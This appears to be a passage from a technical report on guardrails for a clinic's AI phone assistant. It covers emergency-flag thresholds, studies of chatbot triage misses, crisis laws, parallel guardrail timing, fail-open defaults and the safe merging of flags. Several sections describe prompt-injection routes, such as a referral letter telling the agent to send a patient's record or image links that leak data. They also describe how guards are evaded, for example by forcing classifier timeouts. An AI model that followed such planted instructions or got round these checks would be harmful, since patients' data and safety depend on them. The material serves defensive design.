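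The paper reports an escalation error rate of 0.07%, down from 0.32% in the previous version. The main model without its supervisors had an error rate of 7.4%, which is the paper's best argument for using separate checks. However, the paper doesn't give a sample size for the 0.07%, and the figure doesn't distinguish missed emergencies from needless transfers.

That distinction matters because emergencies are rare. In August 2025, Polaris transferred 0.26% of connected calls to a person immediately. Polaris would have missed about one emergency in five (0.07 out of 0.33) if the 0.07% error rate was also a share of connected calls, every transfer was justified, and every error was a missed emergency. Mukherjee and colleagues classify all the errors as harmless, so the true miss rate is probably much lower. But a system that never transferred anyone would also be right on more than 99% of calls,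 and only a miss rate among real emergencies would distinguish it from Polaris.

The same problem applies to the fall in immediate transfers, from 1.22% of calls in June 2025 to 0.26% in August. The company presents this as a reduction in unnecessary transfers, which it may be, but the rate would also fall if the system had started to miss emergencies.

### When an emergency flag should fire

A needless transfer wastes a few minutes of a nurse's time, while a missed heart attack may kill someone. The threshold should reflect that difference. Let p be the probability that a message describes an emergency, c_false the cost of a false alarm and c_miss the cost of a miss. If the program raises the flag, its expected cost is (1 − p)c_false, since it only loses something when there is no emergency. If it doesn't, the expected cost is p·c_miss. Raising the flag is cheaper when

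(1 − p)c_false < p·c_miss

which rearranges to

p > c_false / (c_false + c_miss)

Suppose a missed emergency is 199 times as bad as a needless transfer. The threshold for transferring a caller is then 1/200, or 0.5%. If 1,000 callers each have a 2% chance of being in an emergency, transferring all of them means 980 needless transfers, while transferring none means 20 missed emergencies, which are as bad as 3,980 needless transfers. Transferring everyone does about a quarter of the harm, even though 98% of the flags will be false. If each caller's chance were 0.2%, transferring everyone would mean 998 needless transfers to avoid harm equal to only 398, so it would be better not to transfer them.

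The threshold depends on both what the flag detects and what the program does when the flag is set. The figures below are invented to illustrate this.

| Flag and response | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency: transfer to a nurse | 1 | 199 | 0.5% |
| Abuse: ask the caller to stay civil | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| Abuse: end the call | 9 | 1 | 90% |

Ending a call has the highest threshold because ending one by mistake leaves the caller without help. A clinic's threshold should probably be even higher, because some abusive callers also have urgent symptoms such as chest pain.

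ECHO builds a similar preference into its training by giving a weight of 15 to unsafe messages that the classifier is currently missing. If that weight applied to every unsafe message, a cutoff of 0.5 would be equivalent to a cutoff of 1/(1 + 15), or about 6%, on a classifier trained without the weight. The comparison is rough because ECHO weights only the missed messages.

In the formula, p must be a real probability, and a classifier's raw score isn't one. An operator can estimate p by grouping past messages with similar scores and calculating what fraction were emergencies. This takes a lot of data when the threshold is 0.5%, because a group of 200 messages at the threshold would contain one emergency on average. Asking a language model how sure it is won't help much. In the psychiatric tests by Weilnhammer and colleagues, the chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of answers,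 including all 23 in which they missed an emergency.

Those tests do suggest that adjusting thresholds is worthwhile. The 15 chatbots ranked cases by urgency in much the same order and differed mainly in where they drew the lines between categories. The team learned a correction for each chatbot from one set of messages, then applied it to reworded messages about the same cases. Accuracy improved, and the chatbots caught just as many emergencies as before. It is not known whether the corrections would work on new cases.

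*CareGuardAI* (Nasarian, Neog and colleagues, 2026) uses keyword rules and a small model to look for signs of risk. If the message leaves out something important, such as how severe or urgent the symptoms are, the system asks a multiple-choice question before it decides.

The same calculation can include asking the caller a question. Suppose asking carries a penalty of 0.1 for every caller, plus 5 in a real emergency because of the delay, and the answer always shows whether the emergency is real. With the values above, asking has the lowest expected penalty when p is between about 0.05% and 15%. Above 15%, the program should transfer the caller at once. Real answers are less reliable than this assumes, which narrows the range.

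### How often health chatbots miss emergencies

There is more evidence about chatbots' own medical advice than about separate emergency classifiers. That evidence is still relevant because a guard classifier may use one of the same models as its judge, and because it shows what happens when an agent handles an emergency without a flag. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year.

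For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 medical cases and submitted each in 16 variations to ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Among cases that clearly needed an emergency department, the service recommended slower care in 33 of 64 responses (52%).

Those 64 responses covered only two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. A further test with stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta found no misses in 128 responses. Chatbots may therefore do well on textbook emergencies but badly on illnesses where the danger lies in how the patient's condition is changing.

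Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran the same cases through six other models and found that the miss rate depended heavily on the answer format. With the original prompt, which required a letter from A to D, the models missed 17% of the emergencies. After the team rewrote the cases in a patient's words, the models missed 50% when they could answer freely and 21% when they had to answer with a single letter.

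Many of the free-text answers told the patient to get medical care that day, and to go to an emergency department if, for example, a blood sugar reading was high. Two language-model judges scored this as care within 24 to 48 hours, which counted as a miss. Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue that this advice is often reasonable for a first reply, since the patient could check and write back.

An emergency classifier has to produce a fixed label, but asking a model for one directly can make it less accurate. In an earlier experiment by the same team, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right letter for one asthma case in none of 25 attempts, but gave the right advice in all 25 when it could answer freely. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. An operator has to test the exact prompt and model that will run in the agent, because changing either can make a good detector useless.

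Other 2026 tests found lower miss rates, with large differences between models. In the psychiatric tests, the 15 chatbots missed 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%, 95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). In 763 of their 786 errors, they recommended care that was too urgent. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to recommend overly urgent care more often. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested chatbots on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was too slow in 4 of 50 high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11.

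Spotting a crisis doesn't guarantee a good response. *Large language models for late-life depression* scored whether chatbots gave every element of a proper crisis response. ChatGPT did so in 12 of 30 cases, Gemini in 8 and Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, in 4. These results favour a fixed script or a transfer over a reply the model composes, at least for suicidal users.

ChatGPT Health also has something close to a separate flag, a banner that links to a suicide and crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it with the case of a 27-year-old who said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when he described only his symptoms, and in none of 16 when he also included normal lab results. Across 14 versions of suicidal cases, it appeared for only four. It was more reliable for a patient with no method in mind than for patients who had one.

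The study doesn't establish why. The lab results may have made most of the message look like an ordinary medical question, and a check that scores the whole message may have given too little weight to the signs of danger. If so, scoring each sentence separately and keeping the highest score would help, but it would also cause more false alarms. OpenAI replied that it continuously updates and refines the model, according to the news digest Medical Brief, so the banner may behave differently now.

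### Wording that misleads a detector

A simple keyword rule flags both "I have chest pain" and "I don't have chest pain" because it ignores negation. A language model can usually distinguish them, but it may give a denial too much weight. A caller who denies wanting to kill himself may still be too confused to eat or stay safe, and chatbots missed some emergencies like this in the psychiatric tests.

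A patient may mention that he had a heart attack in 2019, and referral letters often include such history. The classifier therefore needs the time of the event and the source of the text as inputs. It should not discard every sentence in the past tense, because past events also raise current risk. Chest pain should trigger the flag at a lower threshold in someone who has already had a heart attack.

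People sometimes report an emergency involving someone else, such as a parent who has collapsed or a friend who has sent a goodbye message. Weilnhammer and colleagues wrote 24% of their test messages from another person's point of view, partly because someone who is badly confused is unlikely to start the conversation. Software built around one patient's record can handle these reports poorly. For example, Guan and colleagues designed Healink to end the session if a question concerns a different person, as when a child who is a patient asks about a grandparent. The router should catch an obvious emergency before that check runs, but if it misses a less obvious one, Healink could give the user an explanation and close the session.

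Family and friends can also mislead the system by playing down symptoms. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added a remark from them that the symptoms were nothing serious, ChatGPT Health's recommendation changed in 13.3% of borderline cases, compared with 3.3% without the remark. Nearly all of the changed recommendations were still medically acceptable, so the finding is a concern for borderline cases more than for clear emergencies.

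A person in an emergency may never name the danger. "Who would look after my cat?" can be a question about a holiday or about suicide, and a classifier can tell which only from the rest of the conversation. It should therefore read earlier turns as well as the latest message. Most published tests don't check this skill. *CARE-Bench* points out that a test with a single message can't show whether a system changes its advice when the patient reveals more.

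Current evidence for using tone of voice as another clue is weak. ECHO has a separate module that estimates emotion, pain and depression from speech. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.685 for pain and 0.538 for depression, and Külçe and colleagues say that short clips give limited evidence for depression screening. The module's estimates go to the main model as background and don't raise an emergency flag by themselves.

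**Speech recognition.** On a phone line, the classifier reads a transcript, and one misheard word can reverse its meaning. Mukherjee and colleagues say typical errors include hearing "no" as "now" and "five" as "fine". If the clinic's assistant asks whether the caller can breathe normally, his "no" is the only sign of the emergency. Polaris double-checks one-word answers by listing words that sound similar and having another model pick the one that best fits the conversation. In the company's own tests, this cut errors on single words from 2.4% to 0.2% and added about 100 milliseconds.

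Drug names are harder to transcribe, and general Arabic speech recognition often gets more than 30% of words wrong on them, according to the same paper. A crisis rule that requires a medication word, like ECHO's, can't fire if the recogniser garbles the drug name. Giving the classifier several possible transcripts would help, as would having the agent ask again whenever the recogniser has low confidence in a word that could determine whether the flag is set.

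### What the law requires in a crisis

New York and California require operators of companion chatbots, which are designed to maintain a social or emotional relationship with the user, to detect crises. New York's law took effect in November 2025. An operator must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm in what users write, and must refer those users to a crisis service such as the 988 lifeline. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

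California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a protocol that keeps the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. Under the protocol, operators must refer users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm to a crisis service, and they must publish the protocol's details. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many of these referrals they made, so they will need to store the flag and the action that followed. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

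Both laws exclude bots that a business uses only for customer service, and that exclusion probably covers the clinic's telephone assistant as long as it handles only bookings and records. As enacted, neither law sets a maximum miss rate, and their crisis duties cover suicide and self-harm but not chest pain or threats to other people. An operator could comply by making reasonable efforts at detection, even if its detector misses many users in danger.

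## Running the checks while the model works

A flag can prevent an action only if it reaches the controller before the tool runs. That depends on how fast the classifiers are and where the program makes the agent wait.

### Three arrangements

The program can run the checks first and start the model only if they raise no flags. It can also start both at once and hold every tool call at a gate until the checks finish, as in the five-step design. Or it can start both at once with no gate, so that tools run as soon as the model calls them and a flag stops the run only if it arrives in time.

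Let M be the time the model takes to write its first tool call, and let Cᵢ be the time classifier i takes to return a verdict. If the classifiers run in parallel with each other, they all finish within max Cᵢ, the time the slowest one takes. The times below assume that M is 900 milliseconds.

| Arrangement | Earliest start of the first tool | Classifiers at 60, 80 and 120 ms | Slowest classifier at 1.9 s |
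|---|---|---|---|
| Checks before the model | M + max Cᵢ | 1,020 ms | 2,800 ms |
| Checks beside the model, with a gate | max(M, max Cᵢ) | 900 ms | 1,900 ms |
| Checks beside the model, no gate | M | 900 ms | 900 ms |

The 1.9 seconds is the median time of Parallax's encoder. The gated arrangement is faster than checking first by min(M, max Cᵢ), the shorter of the model's time and the slowest classifier's time. It saves 120 milliseconds with the fast classifiers and 900 milliseconds with the slow one.

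Removing the gate saves time only on turns when a tool runs before the classifiers have returned a verdict. The fast classifiers return theirs 780 milliseconds before the model finishes, so removing the gate saves no time. With the slow classifier, removing it saves one second, but the tool runs for that second without a verdict.

These delays add up over a long run. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps and reads a new document before each one. Checking each document first adds 2.4 seconds with the fast classifiers and 38 seconds with the slow one. With a gate, the fast classifiers add nothing and the slow one adds 20 seconds.

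The formulas assume that the classifiers don't slow each other down, but they may if they share a processor. NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* recommends parallel execution mainly for checks that wait on outside services or that are independent and share no state. The classifiers write their flags to a shared record, so the program has to keep one classifier's write from erasing another's.

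Some checks can't overlap with the model because they read the tool call that it has to write first. These checks include MAS-Guard's check for unintended tool calls and Parallax's encoder, so the encoder's 1.9 seconds would be added to the model's time even with a gate. If the slowest of these checks takes D, the first tool starts at max(M, max Cᵢ) + D. It makes sense to run slow classifiers on the incoming text while the model works, and to limit the checks at the gate to quick rules wherever possible.

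### The race in OpenAI's Agents SDK

OpenAI's Agents SDK, its toolkit for building agents, originally didn't make agents wait for input checks to finish. In March 2025, a developer, rach (2025), pointed out on GitHub in *Wait to run the Agent first step until Input guardrails is complete* that version 0.0.7 started the input guardrail and the agent's first step together. If an operator used a guardrail to forbid deleting files, an agent with access to the file system might delete one before the guardrail tripped.

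rach proposed making the agent wait. A maintainer closed the proposal three days later, saying that this was the intended and documented behaviour, and suggested running the check in ordinary code before starting the agent. When rach asked for the reason, the maintainer answered that it was latency: if the check passes, the agent has already made progress. That is a good reason when the first step only writes text, but it doesn't cover an agent that can delete files in its first step.

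In a later bug report, *Input guardrail tripwire allows tool execution to continue after exception is raised*, adeelmc described a worse problem. A guardrail in version 0.1.0 reportedly tripped and raised its error correctly, but OpenAI's traces showed tools executing afterwards. A slow check explains why a tool might run before the verdict, but not after it. The error may have reached the calling program without stopping the agent's own task, though the report doesn't establish this, and it rests on one user's traces.

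In late 2025 the toolkit gained a setting, `run_in_parallel`, that lets developers make the model wait for the checks. A contributor, RVV-karma, wrote documentation for the setting, which was to be merged after the feature was released in version 0.5.x.

Parallel execution is still the default. OpenAI's documentation recommends the blocking mode to developers who "prefer safety and cost over latency". OpenAI suggests parallel checks in its developer guide when low latency matters more than avoiding "speculative work". That phrase suits wasted text but understates the harm of a deleted file. The guide's code example uses the blocking mode.

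The blocking mode runs the checks before the model starts, and the parallel mode runs them alongside the model but doesn't hold the agent's actions until they finish. A developer could add that hold with a tool guardrail, a check that the toolkit runs before each call to a custom function. The guardrail would wait for the parallel check to finish and reject the call if that check had raised a flag.

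This gate would miss some actions, because tool guardrails don't apply to tools that OpenAI hosts, or to the built-in tools for controlling a computer, running shell commands and patching files. OpenAI's *ガードレール*, the Japanese edition of the documentation, adds that they also don't apply to handoffs, in which one agent passes the conversation to another. An agent with any of these tools is safer in the blocking mode.

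Both modes can also miss indirect injections, because input guardrails check only the initial user input. If the clinic's assistant used a tool to fetch the referral letter halfway through the call, no input guardrail would check it.

### A toolkit with the gate built in

Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails* describes a parallel mode in which the guard starts alongside the model. If the guard finds a violation, the program cancels the model call at once. If the model finishes first, the program holds its response, including any tool calls, until the guard reaches a verdict.

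One of Pydantic's optional modes starts tool calls while the model is still writing, so the first call may be ready long before the model finishes. Each of these calls also waits for the guard. With only a gate at the end of the model's output, early calls could run before the guard cleared them.

Even with a gate, a parallel guard can only allow or block a prompt, because the model has already received the original, whereas a guard that runs before the model can remove a card number and pass on the rest. Pydantic recommends running fast local checks, such as keyword searches, before the model. These checks add almost no delay, and a prompt they block uses no tokens.

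OpenAI's Guardrails library, which is separate from the Agents SDK, divides the work in a similar way. OpenAI's *Quickstart* gives masking personal data as an example of a check to run before the model, and jailbreak detection as an example of one to run at the same time as the model.

### Why a program can discard words but not a sent email

NVIDIA offers a feature that deliberately does work it may have to throw away. In NVIDIA's *Speculative Generation*, the input checks and the main model start together, and the program handles whichever finishes first:

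- If the checks finish first and find the message unsafe, the program cancels the model call and returns a refusal.
- If the checks finish first and find nothing, the program waits for the model.
- If the model finishes first, the program holds the reply until the verdict arrives, then discards it if the message was unsafe.

A further check reads the reply before the user sees it. The feature is experimental, and operators have to switch it on.

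NVIDIA gives the example of a service in which 2% of requests are unsafe. Running the check alongside the model gets replies to the other 98% sooner but wastes the text generated for the 2%. If the check takes 120 milliseconds and the model takes 900, the program cancels each unsafe request after 13% of its normal running time, which reduces the waste to about 0.3% of all generation time. If the check takes 1.9 seconds, the model finishes every unsafe reply first, and the waste is the full 2%.

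This works because a reply the user hasn't seen exists only in the operator's software. If the program deletes it, the user gets a refusal and nothing else changes. But once the tool has handed an email to a mail server, a copy exists on a machine the clinic doesn't control. Cancelling the agent's run at that point doesn't bring the patient's record back.

Many tools fall between the two. The clinic can cancel a mistaken booking, although it may have turned another patient away in the meantime. Looking up free appointments changes nothing, so the program could do this before the classifier finishes and throw away the result if the classifier sets a flag.

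Until the classifier returns its verdict, a program should run only tools that change nothing and send nothing outside the operator's own systems. A tool labeled "read-only" can still send data out. For example, the address of a web page it fetches can contain a patient's name and diagnosis, and whoever runs the site will receive them.

### Watching the run but stopping only the reply

By contrast, *AgentDoG 1.5* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which Kachuee and colleagues tested against MAS-Guard, follows the agent's whole run but intervenes only right before the final reply. Software between the agent and the user copies each tool call and result into a running record. When the agent has drafted its reply, the software holds the draft while the guard model reads the record and decides whether to release it.

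Liu and colleagues give two reasons for not checking every tool call. A long task may involve dozens or hundreds of calls, and checking each one would slow the agent noticeably. Agent frameworks also differ in where they let developers insert code, but the common ones all allow it just before the agent replies.

The team's measurements support the first reason more strongly than their summary suggests. They emphasise that the guard produces its first token in under a second, but at the average speeds they report, a full verdict from the 4-billion-parameter version takes roughly 8 to 10 seconds, because it writes about 380 to 490 tokens of analysis and judgment. Twenty checks in a row would add about three minutes. By the same arithmetic, Llama Guard 3 takes less than 0.2 seconds per check, because it writes only a few tokens.

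The team tested the guard on an OpenClaw agent, which can work with files, web pages and other applications. The figures show how many runs still ended in an unsafe final reply.

| Benchmark | No guard | Llama Guard 3 | AgentDoG 1.5 (4B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawSafety | 9 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| AgentHazard, leaks of hidden instructions | 109 of 260 | 109 of 260 | 70 of 260 |
| CIK-Bench, selected cases | 33 of 35 | 14 of 35 | 15 of 35 |

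The clearest advantage is on AgentHazard, where Llama Guard prevented nothing. The other two samples are small, and the two guards differ by only one case in each.

The choice of cases matters more than the scores. Liu and colleagues kept only attacks that blocking the final reply could still prevent. They kept 35 cases from CIK-Bench, because many of the original attacks do their harm earlier, through actions outside the conversation. In ClawSafety, a reply counted as unsafe if it indicated that the agent had completed a harmful financial action. Withholding that reply would not reverse a payment already made, and people might take longer to notice it.

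Like any check on the reply, this guard would come too late to keep the patient's record inside the clinic. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend adding permission rules, checks on selected tools, and human approval for high-risk actions. A guard that reads the whole run can still complement checks on single calls, because it can recognise patterns spread over several steps that those checks may miss.

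### How often a verdict is missing

A gate solves the race only if the classifiers' verdicts arrive on time. If each of three classifiers is on time in 99% of turns and their delays are independent, about 3% of turns reach the gate with at least one verdict missing. If all three depend on the same server, an outage there stops all three verdicts at once.

The controller can't wait indefinitely, so it needs a deadline. If the deadline is d milliseconds after the start of the turn, the first tool can start no later than max(M, d), and the full formula becomes

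max(M, min(max Cᵢ, d))

The 1.9-second classifier misses a 1.5-second deadline, so the controller has to decide without its verdict. The controller changes the flag from pending to error and applies the operator's rule for errors.

The deadline can differ between tools. A caller will hardly notice if the clinic takes five seconds longer to send his record to a specialist, so the controller can wait for a slow verdict before allowing the transfer, but it can allow a lookup of free appointments without waiting.

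### Retrying and cancelling

Running checks while the model works also leaves time to retry a failed check. Three attempts limited to 300 milliseconds each fit into the 900 milliseconds the model needs. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of failing, all three fail about once in a million turns. Retries help with a dropped connection, but they do little during an outage or when the text crashes the classifier.

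A program can safely repeat a check because the check only reads, but repeating a tool call may repeat its effects. In Pydantic's toolkit, a guard can inspect a tool's result and request a retry. According to the documentation, the tool has already run by then, and the retry runs it again. At the clinic, that could mean two bookings or two copies of a record. The program can prevent this by attaching an identifier to each request, provided that the receiving system uses it to ignore repeats.

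Retries can also leave a run stuck. Some developers run agents on Temporal, software that lets a program continue after a crash. According to Pydantic, Temporal retries a guard that hits an unexpected error, by default without limit, so a guard with a permanent bug would neither allow the action nor block it. But Temporal also saves each verdict and reuses it when recovering from a crash, so a classifier can't change its answer about the same text.

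If another classifier raises a flag first, the program should cancel the model but let the emergency check finish. In the Agents SDK, the first tripwire stops the run. Suppose the clinic's injection classifier raises its flag after 60 milliseconds and the emergency classifier needs 120. If the program cancels everything at 60, the emergency classifier never flags the caller's chest pain, and he gets a refusal when he needs a nurse.

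A verdict that misses the deadline can still stop the next tool call or alert staff to an action that went through. The program has to store the verdict with its turn, or a late flag from one message could block the next message.

### Failing open and failing closed

When a check gives no verdict, the controller can continue, which is called failing open, or stop, which is called failing closed.

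In November 2025, OpenAI's Guardrails library failed open by default. If a check couldn't run, for instance because its model name was misspelled, the library reported no violation and continued. Developers could choose a strict mode that raised an error instead. The default may have changed, so operators should set this option explicitly. Violations that a check does detect block execution by default, according to OpenAI's documentation.

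The documentation called the permissive default "Fail-Safe Mode", a misleading name for a safety check that switches itself off. A misspelled model name would disable the check on every request, and the controller would receive the same result as if every message were harmless. This is why it helps to give flags an error state separate from "clear".

A programming mistake can have the same effect. Pydantic's guards are supposed to return true for "allow" and false for "block". If a developer returns a classifier's label instead, such as "unsafe", the message goes through because Python treats any non-empty text as true. The toolkit prints a warning when this happens, and Pydantic plans to make it an error. An operator can catch both mistakes by periodically sending a known attack through the live system and checking that the system flags it.

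Failing open lets few attacks through if attacks and classifier failures are unrelated. For example, if 1 message in 1,000 is an attack and the injection verdict is missing in 1% of turns, only 1 turn in 100,000 combines the two. But an attacker who finds that a very long document makes the classifier time out can attach one to every attack, and a check that fails open will then stop none of them.

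Failing closed on everything would stop about 3% of turns at the clinic because of missing verdicts, and nearly all of those turns are harmless. The better choice depends on the tool. By default, a product from the security vendor Arcjet denies a tool call when its check can't reach a verdict, but its screening of incoming text fails open. For cybersecurity agents, OpenAI recommends failing closed if the review of a sensitive action times out.

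The clinic could apply the same idea when the injection verdict is missing:

| Proposed tool call | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Look up free appointments | Run it | It changes nothing and sends nothing outside |
| Book an appointment | Run it and mark it for review | Staff can cancel the booking |
| Send a record outside the clinic | Hold it for a person | Nobody can recall the record |
| Transfer the caller to a nurse | Run it | A delay may do more harm than a needless transfer |

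In the Agents SDK, a program can save the state of a run that is paused for a person's approval, then resume the same run once somebody has approved or rejected the call. The program doesn't have to keep running while the call is on hold.

"Open" and "closed" are less useful terms for a missing emergency verdict, because blocking the agent's tools doesn't help someone with chest pain. Without a verdict, the controller can only estimate the probability of an emergency from how common emergencies are among callers. If 1 call in 500 is an emergency, that probability is 0.2%. Under the invented figures from the section on emergencies, this is too low to justify a transfer, but well within the range where the assistant should ask whether the problem is urgent.

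### Streamed replies

Many assistants stream their replies, showing or speaking each part as soon as the model produces it. A safety check may then finish too late, because a program can't take back a sentence that the user has already read or heard.

Streaming also gives the checks less time. A check on a tool call must finish by the time the model has written the whole call, while a check on a streamed reply must finish by the time the model produces its first words. Suppose those first words take 300 milliseconds. A classifier that takes 120 milliseconds finishes in time, but one that takes 1.9 seconds is 1.6 seconds late. At 50 tokens a second, the user would have about 60 words on the screen by then.

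A phone assistant has more time for the checks, because speech is slower than text. At 150 words a minute, the caller would hear about four words in those 1.6 seconds. The assistant could also play a fixed phrase such as "One moment, please", which needs no check, while it waits for the verdicts.

Toolkits handle streamed replies differently. When NVIDIA's software receives a streaming request, it drops speculative generation, runs the checks first and issues a warning. Pydantic's parallel mode streams text to the user while the guard is still running. If the guard then blocks the message, a refusal replaces the text the user has seen, but if the whole reply has already gone out, the program gets an error. An operator who can't accept that risk can hold back the text until the input flags are clear, so the first words appear at max(F, max Cᵢ).

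Checks on the reply are harder to run while the model works, because they need text it hasn't written yet. Pydantic's output guard inspects only the finished output, so if the reply is streamed, the user has already seen it by the time the guard runs. One compromise is to check each sentence before releasing it. At 50 tokens a second, a 20-word sentence takes about half a second to write, and the check adds to that delay. The classifier should receive all the text so far with each new sentence, because an answer can be harmful as a whole even if every sentence looks harmless.

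Streamed text can cause an action without a tool call. If a chat window loads images automatically, an injection can make the model write an image address that contains private data, and the window will send that data to the server at that address as soon as the text appears. Software that displays streamed replies should not load outside addresses until the checks have finished.

The gate before tools works the same way whether or not the reply streams. The Agents SDK, for example, pauses a streamed run for approval and resumes it from the saved state. But a model often generates text announcing an action before it generates the tool call. The clinic's caller may hear "I'm sending your record now" just before the controller blocks the tool call, so the override also has to include a correction that the clinic didn't send the record.

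## Recording the flags in shared state

The controller decides what to do from the stored flags, so an error in storing or reading them can prevent a correct verdict from having any effect. A classifier may detect the caller's chest pain in 120 milliseconds, but the controller may still not connect him to a nurse, because another classifier's verdict overwrote the first or because the controller read the verdict on an earlier message.

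### What a flag record contains

The record for the clinic's referral letter could look like this:

| Field | Example | Why the controller or operator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk type | Prompt injection | The right response depends on the risk |
| Status | Raised | One of pending, clear, raised or error |
| Score | 0.97 | The operator can test other thresholds later |
| Classifier version | Detector 3.2, threshold 0.85 | Scores from different versions aren't comparable |
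| Input judged | Letter 17, with a fingerprint of its text | The verdict applies only to this text |
| Time | Turn 4, 10:02:31 | Late and old verdicts are easy to spot |
| Expiry | When nothing derived from the letter is in use | Some flags should outlast the turn |

The fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a program computes from the text. If anyone changes a single character, the code changes too.

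The program should create the record with the status "pending" before it starts the classifier. A pending record makes the gate wait until the deadline. A true-or-false field would have to start as false, which would mean both "the classifier found nothing" and "the classifier hasn't finished", and the controller would run the tool in either case. If the classifier crashed, the field would stay false for the rest of the call.

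The gate should also treat a missing record as pending and wait. LangChain, which develops the agent framework LangGraph, warns that renaming a field drops its saved value in existing conversations. If the clinic's developer renamed `emergency` to `medical_emergency` while a call was on hold, a raised flag would be lost.

Each verdict has to identify the input it covers, because new input keeps arriving during a conversation. Suppose a caller asks for an appointment, and the injection classifier clears that message. Two turns later, the assistant fetches the referral letter, and the model proposes sending the record while the classifier is still checking the letter. If there is only one injection field for the whole call, it still reads "clear" from the first message, and the controller allows the record to be sent.

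With one record per risk and input, the gate can check that it has every verdict it needs. If X is the set of texts in the model's context and R(x) is the set of risks that apply to text x, all the checks have finished when

status(r, x) ≠ pending, for every x in X and every r in R(x)

Most of these verdicts will already exist from earlier turns, so only new text needs new checks. An emergency classifier that also reads earlier turns is an exception because its input is the whole conversation up to the latest message, so the fingerprint should cover all of it.

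A verdict on a proposed tool call needs a fingerprint of the tool's name and arguments. Otherwise, the agent could use a verdict that cleared sending the record to a specialist to send it somewhere else. If a staff member corrects the address while approving the call, the fingerprint no longer matches and the check has to run again.

### When one verdict erases another

Suppose the clinic's classifiers all write to one field, `latest_verdict`. The caller, now calm, says politely that the pain has spread to his left arm. The toxicity classifier usually takes 80 milliseconds and the emergency classifier 120. The field therefore reads "toxicity: clear" and then "emergency: raised", and the controller transfers the call.

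On a busy afternoon, the toxicity classifier takes 150 milliseconds, so its "toxicity: clear" arrives last and replaces "emergency: raised". The controller finds no emergency flag and doesn't transfer him. Both classifiers gave the right answer. A developer who tested the system on a quiet server would probably never notice the bug.

Giving each risk its own field fixes this if each classifier writes only its own field. Some programs instead read all the flags, change one and write the whole set back. If both classifiers read the set while everything is pending, the emergency classifier writes back "emergency: raised, toxicity: pending". The toxicity classifier then overwrites this with "emergency: pending, toxicity: clear", which erases the alarm. The gate keeps waiting because the emergency flag is pending again. With true-or-false fields, the emergency flag would have gone back to false.

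Sometimes several programs write to the same field, such as when a keyword rule and a learned classifier both look for emergencies. A merge rule, which LangGraph calls a reducer, determines how the writes combine. The usual default is to keep only the last write. Oracle's *State Reducers*, a guide to its agent framework, describes this default and lists keeping the maximum among the alternatives. Keeping the maximum is better for a safety flag because, if "raised" ranks above "clear", a keyword rule that finds nothing can't clear a flag that the classifier raised.

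Different risks need separate fields, even if each field keeps the maximum of the verdicts written to it. If toxicity and emergency verdicts shared a field, a value of "raised" wouldn't indicate which risk it referred to, so the controller couldn't choose between finding a nurse and asking the caller to stay civil.

### Why a maximum gives the same result in any order

Taking a maximum has three useful properties:

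- It is commutative: max(a, b) = max(b, a). It makes no difference which classifier finishes first.
- It is associative: max(a, max(b, c)) = max(max(a, b), c). A program can combine two verdicts now and add the third later.
- It is idempotent: max(a, a) = a. Writing the same verdict twice changes nothing.

Together, these mean that the final value depends only on which verdicts arrived, not on when or how often they arrived. Repeated writes are normal when an agent runs. According to LangChain, LangGraph reruns the affected step from the start after an interruption or a retry, so a classifier can easily report the same verdict twice.

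Other merge rules lack at least one of these properties. "Last write wins" isn't commutative, which is why the clinic lost its alarm. Counting the raised flags is commutative and associative, but a retry would count one alarm twice. Adding each verdict to a list loses nothing, though the order depends on timing and the list may contain duplicates. A list works well if the controller takes the maximum when reading the list.

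Ties also need a rule. If two verdicts are both "raised" but have different scores, and the program keeps whichever arrived first, the stored score depends on timing again. The program can avoid this by comparing status first, then score, then the classifier's name and version.

"Pending" is harder to rank. Suppose the referral letter is long, so the injection classifier reads it in three parts, and the last part contains the instruction to send the record. If all three parts share a field and "pending" ranks below "clear", the first part's "clear" replaces "pending", and the gate can open before the classifier reaches the instruction. If "pending" ranks above "clear", the field can never become clear.

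The solution is to give each part its own record and combine them only when the controller reads them. The two steps need different orders:

- Within one record: pending < error < clear < raised. A successful retry can replace an error, but a repeated "pending" can't replace a verdict.
- Across the parts of a letter: clear < error < pending < raised. One raised part flags the whole letter at once, a pending part otherwise makes the gate wait, and the letter is clear only if every part is.

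The controller should combine records separately for each risk, so that a raised injection flag doesn't cut short the wait for an emergency verdict.

A maximum can never go down, so it can't clear a flag. If a nurse speaks to the caller and finds he has pulled a muscle, her writing "clear" to the emergency record has no effect. Allowing her update to bypass the merge rule would bring back the problem of lost writes. For example, if the caller said he couldn't breathe just as she cleared the first alarm, her "clear" could erase the new one.

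It is safer to store the release as a separate record of the one flag it applies to, who released it and when. A flag is in force if its status is "raised" and no release applies to it. The new alarm comes from a different message, so the nurse's release doesn't affect it. The system only adds flags and releases, so they can still arrive in any order.

### Evidence from real bug reports

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, collected 861 problem reports from 13 open-source agent frameworks. They classified 783 as workflow bugs, meaning that the developer had connected the steps wrongly and the fault left a trace in the code. In about three quarters of these bugs, a diagram of the steps would have looked correct because the fault lay in how a step behaved, such as how a field merged its writes.

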